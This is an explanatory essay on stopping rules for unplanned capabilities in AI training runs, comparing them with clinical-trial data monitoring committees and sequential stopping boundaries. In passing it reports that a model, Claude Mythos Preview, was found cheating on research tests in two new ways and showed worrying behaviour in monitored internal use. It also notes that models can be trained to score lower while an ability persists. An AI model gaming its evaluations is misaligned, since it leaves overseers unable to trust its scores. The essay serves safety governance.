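# Stopping rules for unexpected capabilities during AI development runs

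## Unplanned capabilities and the choices they force

Companies that develop AI models test them during training, and the tests sometimes reveal an ability that nobody set out to produce. For example, a model meant to help programmers may turn out to find and exploit security flaws unaided, a skill useful for both repairing and attacking software. The developer must then decide, often within days and from a handful of results, whether to continue training, stop, or gather more evidence first. A stopping rule settles part of that decision in advance through a written agreement about which findings lead to which action and who decides. Medical researchers have used such rules in clinical trials for decades, and AI developers began writing theirs around 2023.

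Here, an unplanned capability means an ability that the developer did not aim for, or did not expect at that stage or strength. The definition is broad so that it covers skill at cyberattack, the ability that caused the most alarm in 2026. Developers had been testing for that skill for years, but were surprised by how strong it had become.

### From pre-training to release

A development run is a period of training or testing one AI model, before or alongside its release. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, it starts with pre-training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text as the training software adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something people can use. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning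 (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as writing proofs or programs and receives a reward when it succeeds. After that, the developer's staff usually work with the model for a while before releasing it to selected partners or to everyone.

These stages overlap in practice. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before announcing it.

Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model at that moment. Engineers can resume training from a checkpoint, test it, or train it differently while the original run continues. Developers run most capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, on checkpoints or on the finished model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic schedule, which is to study weaker models before a large run begins, try to forecast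 what the run will produce, and then test at regular intervals during the run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a version of this. The company ran its automated tests for biological and chemical risk on several checkpoints and reported the highest score for each test. It also tested a variant without safeguards, so that it would not mistake refusal for inability. Tests that needed many hours from human experts took too long to run on several checkpoints, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint with comparable automated scores. Results from the slowest tests, which are often the most realistic, therefore tend to describe a model that training has already changed.

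A test result also depends, sometimes heavily, on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, using a simple scaffold (the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and instructions). The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62%. In a test of speeding up a piece of computer code, Anthropic treats a 200-fold gain as equal to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold gain as equal to forty hours. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold gain with the standard scaffold, below both thresholds, and a 427-fold gain with an experimental one, above both.

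### Three kinds of surprise

Some abilities are surprising because nobody had a test for them. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a developer can unintentionally train a model that is skilled at deception or weapons design, and that evaluations cover only what their designers thought of. Such abilities are found in the logs of other tests or in reports from users. For instance, the scores alone from Anthropic's research tests on Claude Mythos Preview would have looked good, but when Anthropic checked the records, it found two ways of cheating on the tests that no earlier model had shown.

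Other abilities already have tests but appear earlier, or prove stronger, than anyone forecast. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tracked cyber skills since 2023, during which time the best models went from barely managing beginners' tasks to completing much harder ones, and it still judged Claude Mythos Preview a step up on that trend. Anthropic had not trained for the skill. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a consequence of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A capability threshold, a level of ability written down in advance at which the developer promises to act, suits this situation well because the developer already knows what to measure.

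The hardest surprises to handle are abilities that earlier tests missed and that appear only with better elicitation or once staff put the model to work. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes one such case. Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before wide internal use, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use by staff. Long tasks on networked systems had been hard to reproduce in a test. This case concerns conduct more than skill, but the two scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that tests can miss skills too. Developers then discover the ability after it arises, perhaps months later. By then it may exist in several checkpoints, in the version that staff use every day, or in a product already on sale, and stopping the current run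 does nothing about those copies.

### Why training produces surprises

Developers can forecast one quantity well. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls smoothly as models grow. A common formula for it is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and researchers estimate the remaining constants from smaller models. E is the floor that no amount of scale removes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such a law on models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on one of 268 million. It held, but only after an exhaustive search for good training settings. With four combinations of settings per model size no law was visible at all, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, they warn, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

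But the loss is an average over an enormous variety of text. A particular skill, such as completing a twenty-step proof, has almost no effect on that average, so the loss can fall smoothly whether the skill improves gradually, suddenly or not at all.

Researchers argued for several years about what those paths look like. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", as quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a review ranging from physics to computer science. On Wei and colleagues' account, models guess at random up to a certain size and then improve sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump could be a mirage produced by how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that measures such as exact-match accuracy jump while the underlying probabilities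 improve smoothly. For example, if an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time answers about 1% of questions correctly. At 90% per token the figure is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%.

The reply explains many jumps, but it should reassure developers less than it seems to, because a model either exploits a security flaw or doesn't, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. It also does not explain everything. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the same training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters. At a given size, some of the resulting models could add numbers longer than those in their training data and others failed, with few in between. As size increased,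 the share of successes rose gradually even where the most common result jumped. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone did not create them. They found a similar split in a half-billion-parameter language model whose last layer they randomly reset and retrained 80 times. The skill in that test was modest, mostly answering multiple-choice questions in the right format, and nobody has run the experiment on a frontier model, where even a second full run would cost too much. If the pattern carries over, a developer who trains one large model is drawing once from a distribution, and a smaller model's failure to show the ability is weak evidence that the large one will lack it.

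Chance also affects when a capability appears during a run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models with 14 to 410 million parameters improved sharply at random points in training, each time when the model learned which earlier parts of the text a task required.

Capabilities can also appear abruptly during reinforcement learning. In the experiments of *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models of 4 and 14 billion parameters earned almost no reward for a long stretch and then improved suddenly, both on programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. While a model cannot yet complete a long task correctly, its rare rewards come mostly from answers that are right by luck despite faulty steps, and these give training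 no useful direction. Once correct attempts are frequent enough to affect training, each one makes the next more likely, and the model quickly comes close to mastering the task. The researchers had chosen the tasks in these experiments, so only the timing of the improvement was unexpected. Even so, the whole rise could happen between two scheduled evaluations, and the earlier one would show a score close to zero.

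### How well developers can forecast particular skills

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction, or improved suddenly. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. Performance on one test of common-sense knowledge was predictable in one research group's experiments but erratic in another's. The analysis uses data from two projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better technique might reduce some of the irregularity.

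Better methods have improved forecasts of what a model will be able to do. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave a half-trained model worked solutions to problems and measured how well it predicted their tokens. A model that cannot yet find a crucial step may still rate that step as likely when it appears in the solution, and this measure improves smoothly long before the test score moves. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a run, they forecast the model's scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. The root mean square error, averaged over the tests, was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training. However, one of the older methods was more accurate on five of the ten tests, and the new method's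 largest error was 6.9 points. All ten tests were multiple-choice and used a single model of 7 billion parameters, and none required the model to work through a long task with tools as an agent.

Forecasts for agents have larger errors. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 existing models, using older models to forecast the scores of the leading ones. The best two methods first predicted an overall measure of ability from a model's release date, then predicted a test score from that measure. They missed by about 8 and 10 points. The researchers then forecast that a well-elicited agent would solve 66% of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles, by January 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic ran. Three more months of progress and the five missing puzzles may explain part of the 34-point gap. The researchers had also warned that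 their forecasts might be too conservative, since they left out the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem. Even so, the miss was several times larger than the method's past errors, and it involved the kind of skill that safety tests are meant to detect.

Another reason forecasts are weakest at the frontier is a shortage of hard tests. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index and tracks its slope. With Claude Mythos Preview, the slope steepened by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the change. The company attributes much of its uncertainty to how few benchmarks are difficult enough to place the model. No forecasting method gives a number for an ability that has no test. Patel and colleagues need an expert's solution to the task, so somebody must already have thought of the task. A rule made only of thresholds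 on named tests will cover listed abilities that arrive early, but it needs a further provision for abilities that nobody listed.

### The range of responses

A developer with a surprising result in hand has at least six options.

| Response | What the developer does | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Trains as planned, perhaps with more frequent tests | How far the ability will grow before anyone understands it |
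| Continue with restrictions | Trains on, but isolates the model, cuts its network and tool access, or limits who may use it | Whether the restrictions will hold for a stronger model |
| Investigate on a separate copy | Sets a checkpoint aside and tests or trains it to find the limits of the ability | What to do with the main run in the meantime |
| Hold | Stops the run for now and keeps the latest checkpoint | What would justify resuming, and when |
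| Roll back | Returns to an earlier checkpoint and discards the training since | Whether the ability will come back |
| Abandon | Ends the run for good | What to do with the saved copies |

Several of these options can be combined. Developers can investigate a copy of the model while training continues or during a hold. This often takes fewer resources than other ways of learning more, but good elicitation may make the copy more dangerous than the model still in training, so the copy needs at least as much security. A hold preserves the work done so far, and its drawbacks are mainly lost time and idle computers. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to have other useful projects ready for those computers and to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates, so that they can afford a hold when they need one.

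Rolling back a model often will not fully solve the problem. If a dangerous skill grew out of general improvement, as Carlini and colleagues say of Claude Mythos Preview, discarding the skill means discarding the improvement, and repeating the same training will probably bring both back. A rollback makes sense when the developer also changes the data, the training tasks or the design of the model. Shevlane and colleagues caution that such changes should address the underlying problem, because it is easy to train a model to score lower on the available tests while the ability persists. They also mention training a smaller or weaker model instead.

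Early proposals tended to focus on the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes five steps. Developers evaluate their models. If a model fails, its developer pauses some activities. Other developers receive notice and pause related work. Researchers analyse the capability that the evaluation found and put precautions in place. Work resumes once it meets safety thresholds. Even in this scheme, the pause covers only "certain research and development activities", and most of the steps concern what leads to the pause and what must happen before it ends.

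A development run includes activities with different risks, so "halt or continue" has been too coarse a question in practice. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in the summer of 2026, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and held back certain large RL runs for longer. When OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber skill in its upcoming model Astra, it paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's 24-hour review delayed staff access. A developer can stop training while employees keep using a dangerous checkpoint, or keep training a model that nobody outside a sealed system can reach, and the second option may well be safer. A useful stopping rule therefore has to specify which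 activity stops and under what condition it can resume.

### Why clinical trials are the comparison

Sponsors of clinical trials, the companies or public bodies that fund and are responsible for them, have faced a similar decision for decades. They start without knowing whether a treatment will help or harm, and the evidence builds up patient by patient. Stopping after early good results can lead doctors to overestimate the benefit, while waiting too long exposes patients to harm or keeps a working treatment from others. The sponsor also has money and reputation at stake. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who examine the results at planned points and advise whether to continue, change or stop, using limits set before the data came in. AI developers also have to decide as evidence accumulates, can do harm by stopping too early or too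 late, and have a stake in the outcome. But a trial follows many patients and concentrates on outcomes named in its protocol, whereas a training run produces one model whose abilities nobody can list in full. Developers can also pause a run and experiment on copies of the model, which is impossible with patients.

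## How a data monitoring committee works

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the new treatment and which receive a placebo or the standard treatment. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough difference in their outcomes suggests that the treatment caused it. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group, which keeps their hopes from influencing the results.

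Blinding also hides harm from the people best placed to notice it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetes itself makes heart attacks more common, so when a patient has one during the trial, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Somebody has to compare the number of heart attacks in each group, and if nobody does so until the trial ends, patients may take a harmful drug for years.

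Neither the doctors who run the trial nor its sponsor is a good choice for this job. A doctor who knew the early trend might recruit different patients or watch the existing ones differently. Trials last for years, and even an honest sponsor may have good reasons to change one midway, for example because another study has made the trial's main measure of success outdated. If the sponsor has already seen which group is ahead, outsiders cannot tell how much that knowledge influenced the change, and no statistical correction removes the doubt. The FDA guidance also warns that an employee who knows the results may reveal them through facial expressions.

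The Greenberg report, written in 1967 by an advisory group to the US National Heart Institute, recommended that outside experts review a trial's results as they accumulate. Government-funded trials of treatments for heart attacks and other deadly conditions were the first to use such committees, and drug companies adopted them widely in the 1990s. US regulations require a committee only for research on emergency patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, the FDA recommends one mainly when patients risk death or serious harm.

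If a trial finishes within weeks, the committee may not meet in time to affect it. For short trials with serious risks, the FDA guidance suggests building in pauses so that the committee can review one group of patients before the next group enrols. An AI developer has a similar problem if its model changes between slow tests, and could also plan pauses.

### Who sits on the committee

The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, sometimes through a steering committee that manages the trial. According to *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), the summary of the British research project DAMOCLES, committees commonly have three to eight people. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who knows how to analyse incomplete results. Some committees add an ethicist or someone who has the disease but is not in the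 trial. One person can easily dominate a group of three or four, while some members of a group of twelve or more hold back in discussion.

A committee that the sponsor selects and pays is never wholly independent of it, so the FDA guidance treats independence as a matter of degree. It recommends that members have no other role in the trial and no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor. Much stricter rules would exclude valuable people, since the researchers who know most about a treatment have often worked with its maker. As a compromise, the FDA lets the sponsor's experts brief the committee but restricts which data they see and which sessions they attend.

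### One meeting, from report to recommendation

The committee's work ideally begins before the first patient enrols. Members read the protocol, the trial's detailed plan, and agree with the sponsor on how they will monitor the trial and when they would recommend stopping it. *Charter for DMCs*, a template from the British DAMOCLES project, suggests showing members a dummy report with empty tables so that they can ask for a different layout before any results exist.

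When an interim analysis is due, a statistician prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers recruitment, dropouts and late or missing data for all groups combined. The closed part gives the outcomes and side effects for each treatment group. Printed copies often label the groups A and B in case a copy is lost, and committee members receive the key separately.

Some researchers would also withhold from the committee which group received which treatment, to make its review more objective. Both the FDA guidance and the DAMOCLES template generally advise against this. A committee normally accepts weaker evidence for stopping a harmful treatment than for declaring a beneficial one proven, so it needs to know which group received the new treatment to apply the right standard.

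Experts disagree more about who should prepare the report. The trial's own statistician knows the data best, and the DAMOCLES template assigns the job to that person. But the same statistician often advises the sponsor on changes to the trial, and can hardly set aside the interim results when doing so. The FDA guidance therefore tends to favor an outside statistician, while acknowledging that the older arrangement has mostly worked well.

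The sponsor's representatives and the lead investigators often attend the first session of the meeting to discuss the open report, explain practical difficulties and pass on relevant news from other studies. They then leave, and the committee members go through the closed report with the statistician who prepared it. If the sponsor insists on having someone in the closed session, the FDA advises the members to finish by meeting alone.

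In the closed session, the members compare the groups on the trial's main outcome, such as deaths or heart attacks, and check the difference against the stopping boundary. They also compare side effects, including kinds that nobody predicted. The FDA guidance calls for this wider comparison because sponsors cannot foresee every reaction to a drug. Some of the many possible side effects will differ between the groups by chance alone, so the committee must judge whether an imbalance is real, and it can ask for further analyses. The wider comparison gives the committee a routine way to notice surprises, which a fixed list of capability thresholds does not provide.

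The members then decide what to recommend. Under the DAMOCLES template, they aim for unanimity and vote only if discussion fails, and the chair may do best to speak last to avoid steering the others. If some members are absent and the rest favour a major step, the chair should contact the absentees before the committee acts.

The committee usually recommends continuing the trial. It can also recommend stopping the trial or one of its treatment groups, lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, telling participants about a new danger, or suspending treatment until an uncertainty is resolved. Such a suspension is much like a hold on a training run.

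The committee's written recommendation reveals as little as possible. In the DAMOCLES template's model letter, the committee congratulates the organisers, calls the trial's question important, recommends no changes and gives an approximate date for the next review. The sponsor would receive the same letter whether the drug looked excellent, useless or slightly worrying. The letter omits the vote count, because a split vote would suggest that the results were close to a decision. If the committee wants a change, it has to disclose something, but the FDA advises giving the sponsor only the data it needs to decide. The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session and generally does not circulate them until the trial is over.

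This secrecy protects the trial, but it also means that while the trial is running, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was careful in recommending that it continue. The choice of members and the rules they work under therefore matter a great deal.

### The committee advises and the sponsor decides

In almost all trials, the committee can recommend stopping the trial but cannot stop it. The sponsor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The argument for this arrangement is that the sponsor is responsible for the trial and so should make the decisions. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* reports that most of the people the project consulted shared this view.

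The committee is similarly free to depart from its own statistical rules. It usually recommends stopping when the results cross a boundary, but it may decide not to if, for example, a strong benefit comes with a new safety concern. Under the DAMOCLES template, members should record their reasons whenever they disregard a stopping guideline.

If the sponsor or its steering committee rejects a recommendation, the template suggests that they meet with the monitoring committee, perhaps with an outside expert as chair. The monitoring committee's members will often have to reveal confidential results at that meeting, so a dispute can damage the trial.

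Regulation makes a committee's advice harder to ignore. When a committee recommends a change because serious and unexpected side effects are more frequent in one group, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report them to the FDA. FDA guidance also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation to the agency, including those about less serious effects. After the trial, the agency may request the committee's records and the data behind each interim analysis, so a sponsor that overrules its committee knows the FDA may later read the committee's reasoning.

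### What the charter settles in advance

The charter sets out these arrangements before anyone has seen results. If members chose their procedure afterwards, critics could suspect them of favouring a particular outcome. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft the charter, and the other then approves it. The DAMOCLES researchers based their ten-section charter template on surveys of trials, interviews with experienced members and detailed studies of four committees that had faced difficult decisions.

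| Section of the template | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The trial's aims and treatments, and the scope of the charter |
| Roles and responsibilities | What the committee is for and what it monitors |
| Before or early in the trial | Whether members comment on the protocol, meet before recruitment starts and sign contracts |
| Composition | Who the members are, how they get a chair, and what the statisticians and trial staff do |
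| Relationships | Whether the committee advises or decides, what members earn, and which interests they must declare |
| Organisation of meetings | How often members meet, and who attends the open and closed sessions |
| Documentation and confidentiality | What each report contains, who sees interim results, and what happens to the papers afterwards |
| Decision making | Which recommendations are possible, what role statistical limits play, and how many members must attend |
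| Reporting | Who receives the recommendation, who keeps minutes, and how to resolve a disagreement |
| After the trial | How the committee appears in publications, and when members may discuss their work |

Much of this is mundane but can matter in a crisis. For example, if the charter does not say who should receive a recommendation to stop, or by when, the organisers must decide while patients are still taking the drug.

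### The FDA's 2006 guidance and 2024 draft

The 2006 guidance describes good practice but is not binding. Ravitz, Geetter and colleagues report in *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* that the FDA issued a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), on 13 February 2024. The draft would also be non-binding, despite the word "rule" in the article's title.

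In 2006 the FDA advised sponsors to limit their use of data monitoring committees, which add cost and complexity, and considered them generally unnecessary in early trials. The 2024 draft notes that sponsors now use them for rare diseases, some early trials and sometimes a whole series of trials of one product. It also specifies what a charter should contain at minimum, and recommends that all members agree to the charter before any interim analysis, ideally before the first patient enrols.

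The draft defines conflicts of interest more broadly than the 2006 text. The 2006 text advises against ongoing financial ties to the sponsor, and the draft adds ties to the sponsor's direct competitors. Both also cover intellectual conflicts, meaning strong existing views about the treatment. In 2006 the FDA wrote that people with such views "may therefore not be optimal" members, while the draft considers them usually inappropriate. The draft also recommends that sponsors vet every candidate for financial and intellectual conflicts, and that the charter describe how.

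The draft also gives more attention to safety data from outside the trial. If another study of the same drug finds liver damage, the committee is well placed to judge whether to continue, because it knows whether its own patients show the same problem and whether the drug is helping them enough to justify the risk. But it should not redesign the trial in response, because its knowledge of the results could bias the new design. Both versions therefore leave most proposals for design changes to the sponsor or steering committee, which have not seen the results. The 2006 text makes an exception for changes that safety requires.

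The two versions differ more on sharing results between trials. In 2006 the FDA reserved sharing for rare and ambiguous cases, typically with the consent of both sponsors. The draft is more open to committees that cover a whole programme of trials, and calls for charters to describe how members may share information. If the FDA holds critical safety data from a related trial, it may ask the sponsor to confirm that the committee knows about them, or to arrange for the committee to meet the agency.

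The draft also separates a warning from a decision to stop. A sponsor may have a separate safety team that compares side effects across several trials and recommends when to notify the FDA. That team should not see how well the drug works. The committee weighs harm against benefit, and may reasonably require stronger evidence to recommend ending a trial than the safety team requires to recommend notifying the FDA. The sponsor can therefore alert the FDA to a possible danger while the trial continues.

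The FDA has not finalized the draft. Its website still marks the 2006 guidance as final, and the trial-services company Advarra confirms in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* that the draft is not in effect. The FDA has not explained the delay, but comments on the draft may account for some of it. The regulatory news service RAPS reports that a trade association of device makers complained that the draft seemed to concern mainly drugs and overlooked trials without a control group.

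### Conflicts of interest

The most obvious conflicts of interest are financial. A member who owns the sponsor's shares, or earns fees for consulting or giving talks, may lose money if the trial stops. A member with a stake in a competing product may gain if the trial fails. The DAMOCLES template covers both cases in a form that every member completes.

The form also covers non-financial interests, including emotional involvement in the trial. A surgeon whose career rests on a technique may find it hard to accept that the technique kills patients, and a researcher who has argued against a drug for years may see harm in random variation. Such interests are hard to measure, and excluding everyone who has an opinion would exclude most experts.

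In many cases, according to the template, members need only declare an interest at the start. The FDA puts more weight on keeping conflicted people off the committee. Disclosure is weak here because it relies on others to discount a biased opinion, and nobody outside the closed session hears the opinions. Exclusion seems better for large financial interests, which a sponsor can avoid by choosing somebody else. For intellectual interests, a mix of declared views may be the best option in a small field.

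Interim results also create a temptation to trade shares, since anyone who knows them can predict how the sponsor's share price will move. The DAMOCLES template tells members not to use the results when trading pharmaceutical shares, and to think carefully before trading shares in companies with competing products. The FDA guidance points out that a sponsor that has not seen the results is less likely to run into trouble under securities law.

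Even so, sponsors often want an early look, for example to decide whether to build a factory. The FDA discourages this. It recommends that sponsors who go ahead send the committee written questions, preferably ones with yes-or-no answers, show the replies only to the few employees who need them, and keep those employees out of the trial's management from then on.

### Vioxx: a committee close to the sponsor

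In 1999 the drug company Merck began a trial called VIGOR to test its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*.

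The committee saw signs of this during the trial. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, who had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, described its deliberations in the *BMJ* in 2007. They wrote that by 1 November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. The committee let the trial continue and asked for a separate analysis of heart problems. Schnitzer, a researcher who ran trials of several similar drugs, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the committee also set a cut-off date for collecting these cases. The published results left out three heart attacks, and the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* later criticised the omission.

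There was a scientific case for continuing. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant that naproxen protected the heart, as Merck and the trial's investigators suggested. However, the committee was poorly placed to judge this credibly. NPR's *Q&A* (2006) reported that conflicts of interest might have prevented the committee from putting patients first. A Merck employee attended all its meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Soon after agreeing to Merck's plan for the heart analysis, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, the chair signed a contract to consult for the company for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. The chair strongly denied any conflict and said that the committee had finished its task.

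None of this proves that Merck's money or its employee changed the recommendation. *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Merck's board spent about $21 million on a review, which concluded that management "acted with integrity". The FDA had not published even a draft of its guidance on committees when VIGOR ran. Under the 2006 text, though, an employee of the sponsor would normally stay out of the closed session, and the chair would have no continuing financial relationship with the company.

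Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label carried no warning about them until April 2002. In September 2004, the committee of a later placebo-controlled trial of rofecoxib stopped that trial because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that more than 80 million people had taken the drug by then and estimates that it may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The paper applies the excess risk from the placebo-controlled trial to every user, but many people took the drug for much less time than the patients in that trial, so the true number is probably lower.

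Another Merck trial, protocol 078, had no committee. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe an analysis in which patients on rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those on placebo. Merck did not promptly share this analysis with the FDA or the public. In July 2001 the company submitted a different analysis that counted only deaths during treatment, with 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. An independent committee would have had both sets of figures, or could have asked for them.

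### Orexigen: a leak that ended a trial

The weight-loss drug Contrave posed a different problem. The FDA wanted evidence that the drug did not greatly increase the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so its maker, Orexigen, ran a trial called LIGHT with about 8,900 patients. The plan allowed an interim analysis after a quarter of the expected heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths had occurred. Orexigen used the result to support its application, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2014 while the trial continued. The interim figures were supposed to remain confidential.

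On 3 March 2015 Orexigen published them in a filing to the US financial regulator, after including them in a patent. They showed 35 such events on Contrave and 59 on placebo, an apparent reduction of 41%. The company's share price rose sharply.

The benefit soon faded. Steven Nissen and colleagues, who led the trial, reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that after half of the expected events had occurred, the totals were 90 on Contrave and 102 on placebo. So the second batch had 55 events on Contrave and 43 on placebo. Early results often swing like this, which is one reason to keep them secret.

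In May 2015 the trial's academic leaders announced that it would end early because the disclosure had compromised it. Nissen and colleagues concluded that Contrave's effect on the heart remained uncertain. Investors sued Orexigen, accusing it of promoting the favourable figures while concealing the later ones, and in 2018 a federal appeals court revived part of their case. A sponsor can therefore ruin a trial by disclosing favourable results, even when the trial's committee has done nothing wrong.

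### AstraZeneca: a committee that objected

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases in data up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring committee had seen more recent data and wrote to the company and the US government bodies that had supported the trial.

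One of these was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the government's medical research agency. On 23 March it announced that the committee was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the vaccine's effectiveness. Two days later the company published an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The final paper, published in September, reported 74%.

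The correction was small, and the vaccine clearly worked. But the public dispute gave people another reason to doubt the company, when several European countries had only just resumed using the vaccine after pausing it over reports of rare blood clots. The dispute also showed how much a committee's influence depends on who receives its advice. AstraZeneca's committee could write to a public body that was involved in the trial and willing to speak out, whereas a committee that reports only to a company has to rely on the company to correct itself.

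## How strong the evidence must be

Two groups of patients who take identical pills will still have somewhat different results by chance. A monitoring committee that checks such a trial often enough will eventually see a difference that looks impressive. To guard against this, the committee's charter sets a stopping boundary that requires stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would need. A developer who tests one checkpoint after another has much the same problem and can use part of the solution.

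### Why repeated looks mislead

Statisticians usually express the difference between two groups as a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of differences due to chance. If the treatment has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers therefore often call a result significant when z falls outside that range, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm.

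That 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look. The University of Washington's course slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give the risk for committees that look more often and stop whenever z passes 1.96. It is 8.3% for two equally spaced looks, 14.2% for five and 24.8% for twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

The risk of a false positive across five looks at the 5% level is less than 25%, mainly because each look includes all the earlier patients again, so a trial with a normal result at the fourth look will probably have one at the fifth. If every look used new data, the risk would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, for five looks and 64% for twenty. Tests of successive checkpoints can come closer to this worse case because each test produces new answers.

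### Three boundaries for five looks

The oldest remedy is J. Haybittle's 1971 proposal to set a very high threshold for every interim look and the ordinary one for the final look. In 1977 Stuart Pocock suggested using the same threshold at every look, and in 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming suggested one that starts very high and then falls. The table shows the z-score needed at each of five equally spaced looks. The p-value in brackets is the probability that a useless treatment would produce a difference at least that large at a single look.

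| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 5 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easiest, but it makes success at the final analysis harder. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 would succeed with no early looks but fails under Pocock's rule. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, notes that many clinicians find this hard to accept. Pocock's boundary also requires more patients. In an example from the University of Washington slides, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 under a boundary of the O'Brien-Fleming type and 195 under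 one of Pocock's type. According to the same slides, Pocock advises against using his own boundary.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary for z at look i of five is 2.04 × √(5/i). The square root comes from treating the evidence as a running total, which is z multiplied by the square root of the fraction of data collected so far. This total must reach 2.04 at every look. When only a fifth of the data are in, that requires a very large difference.

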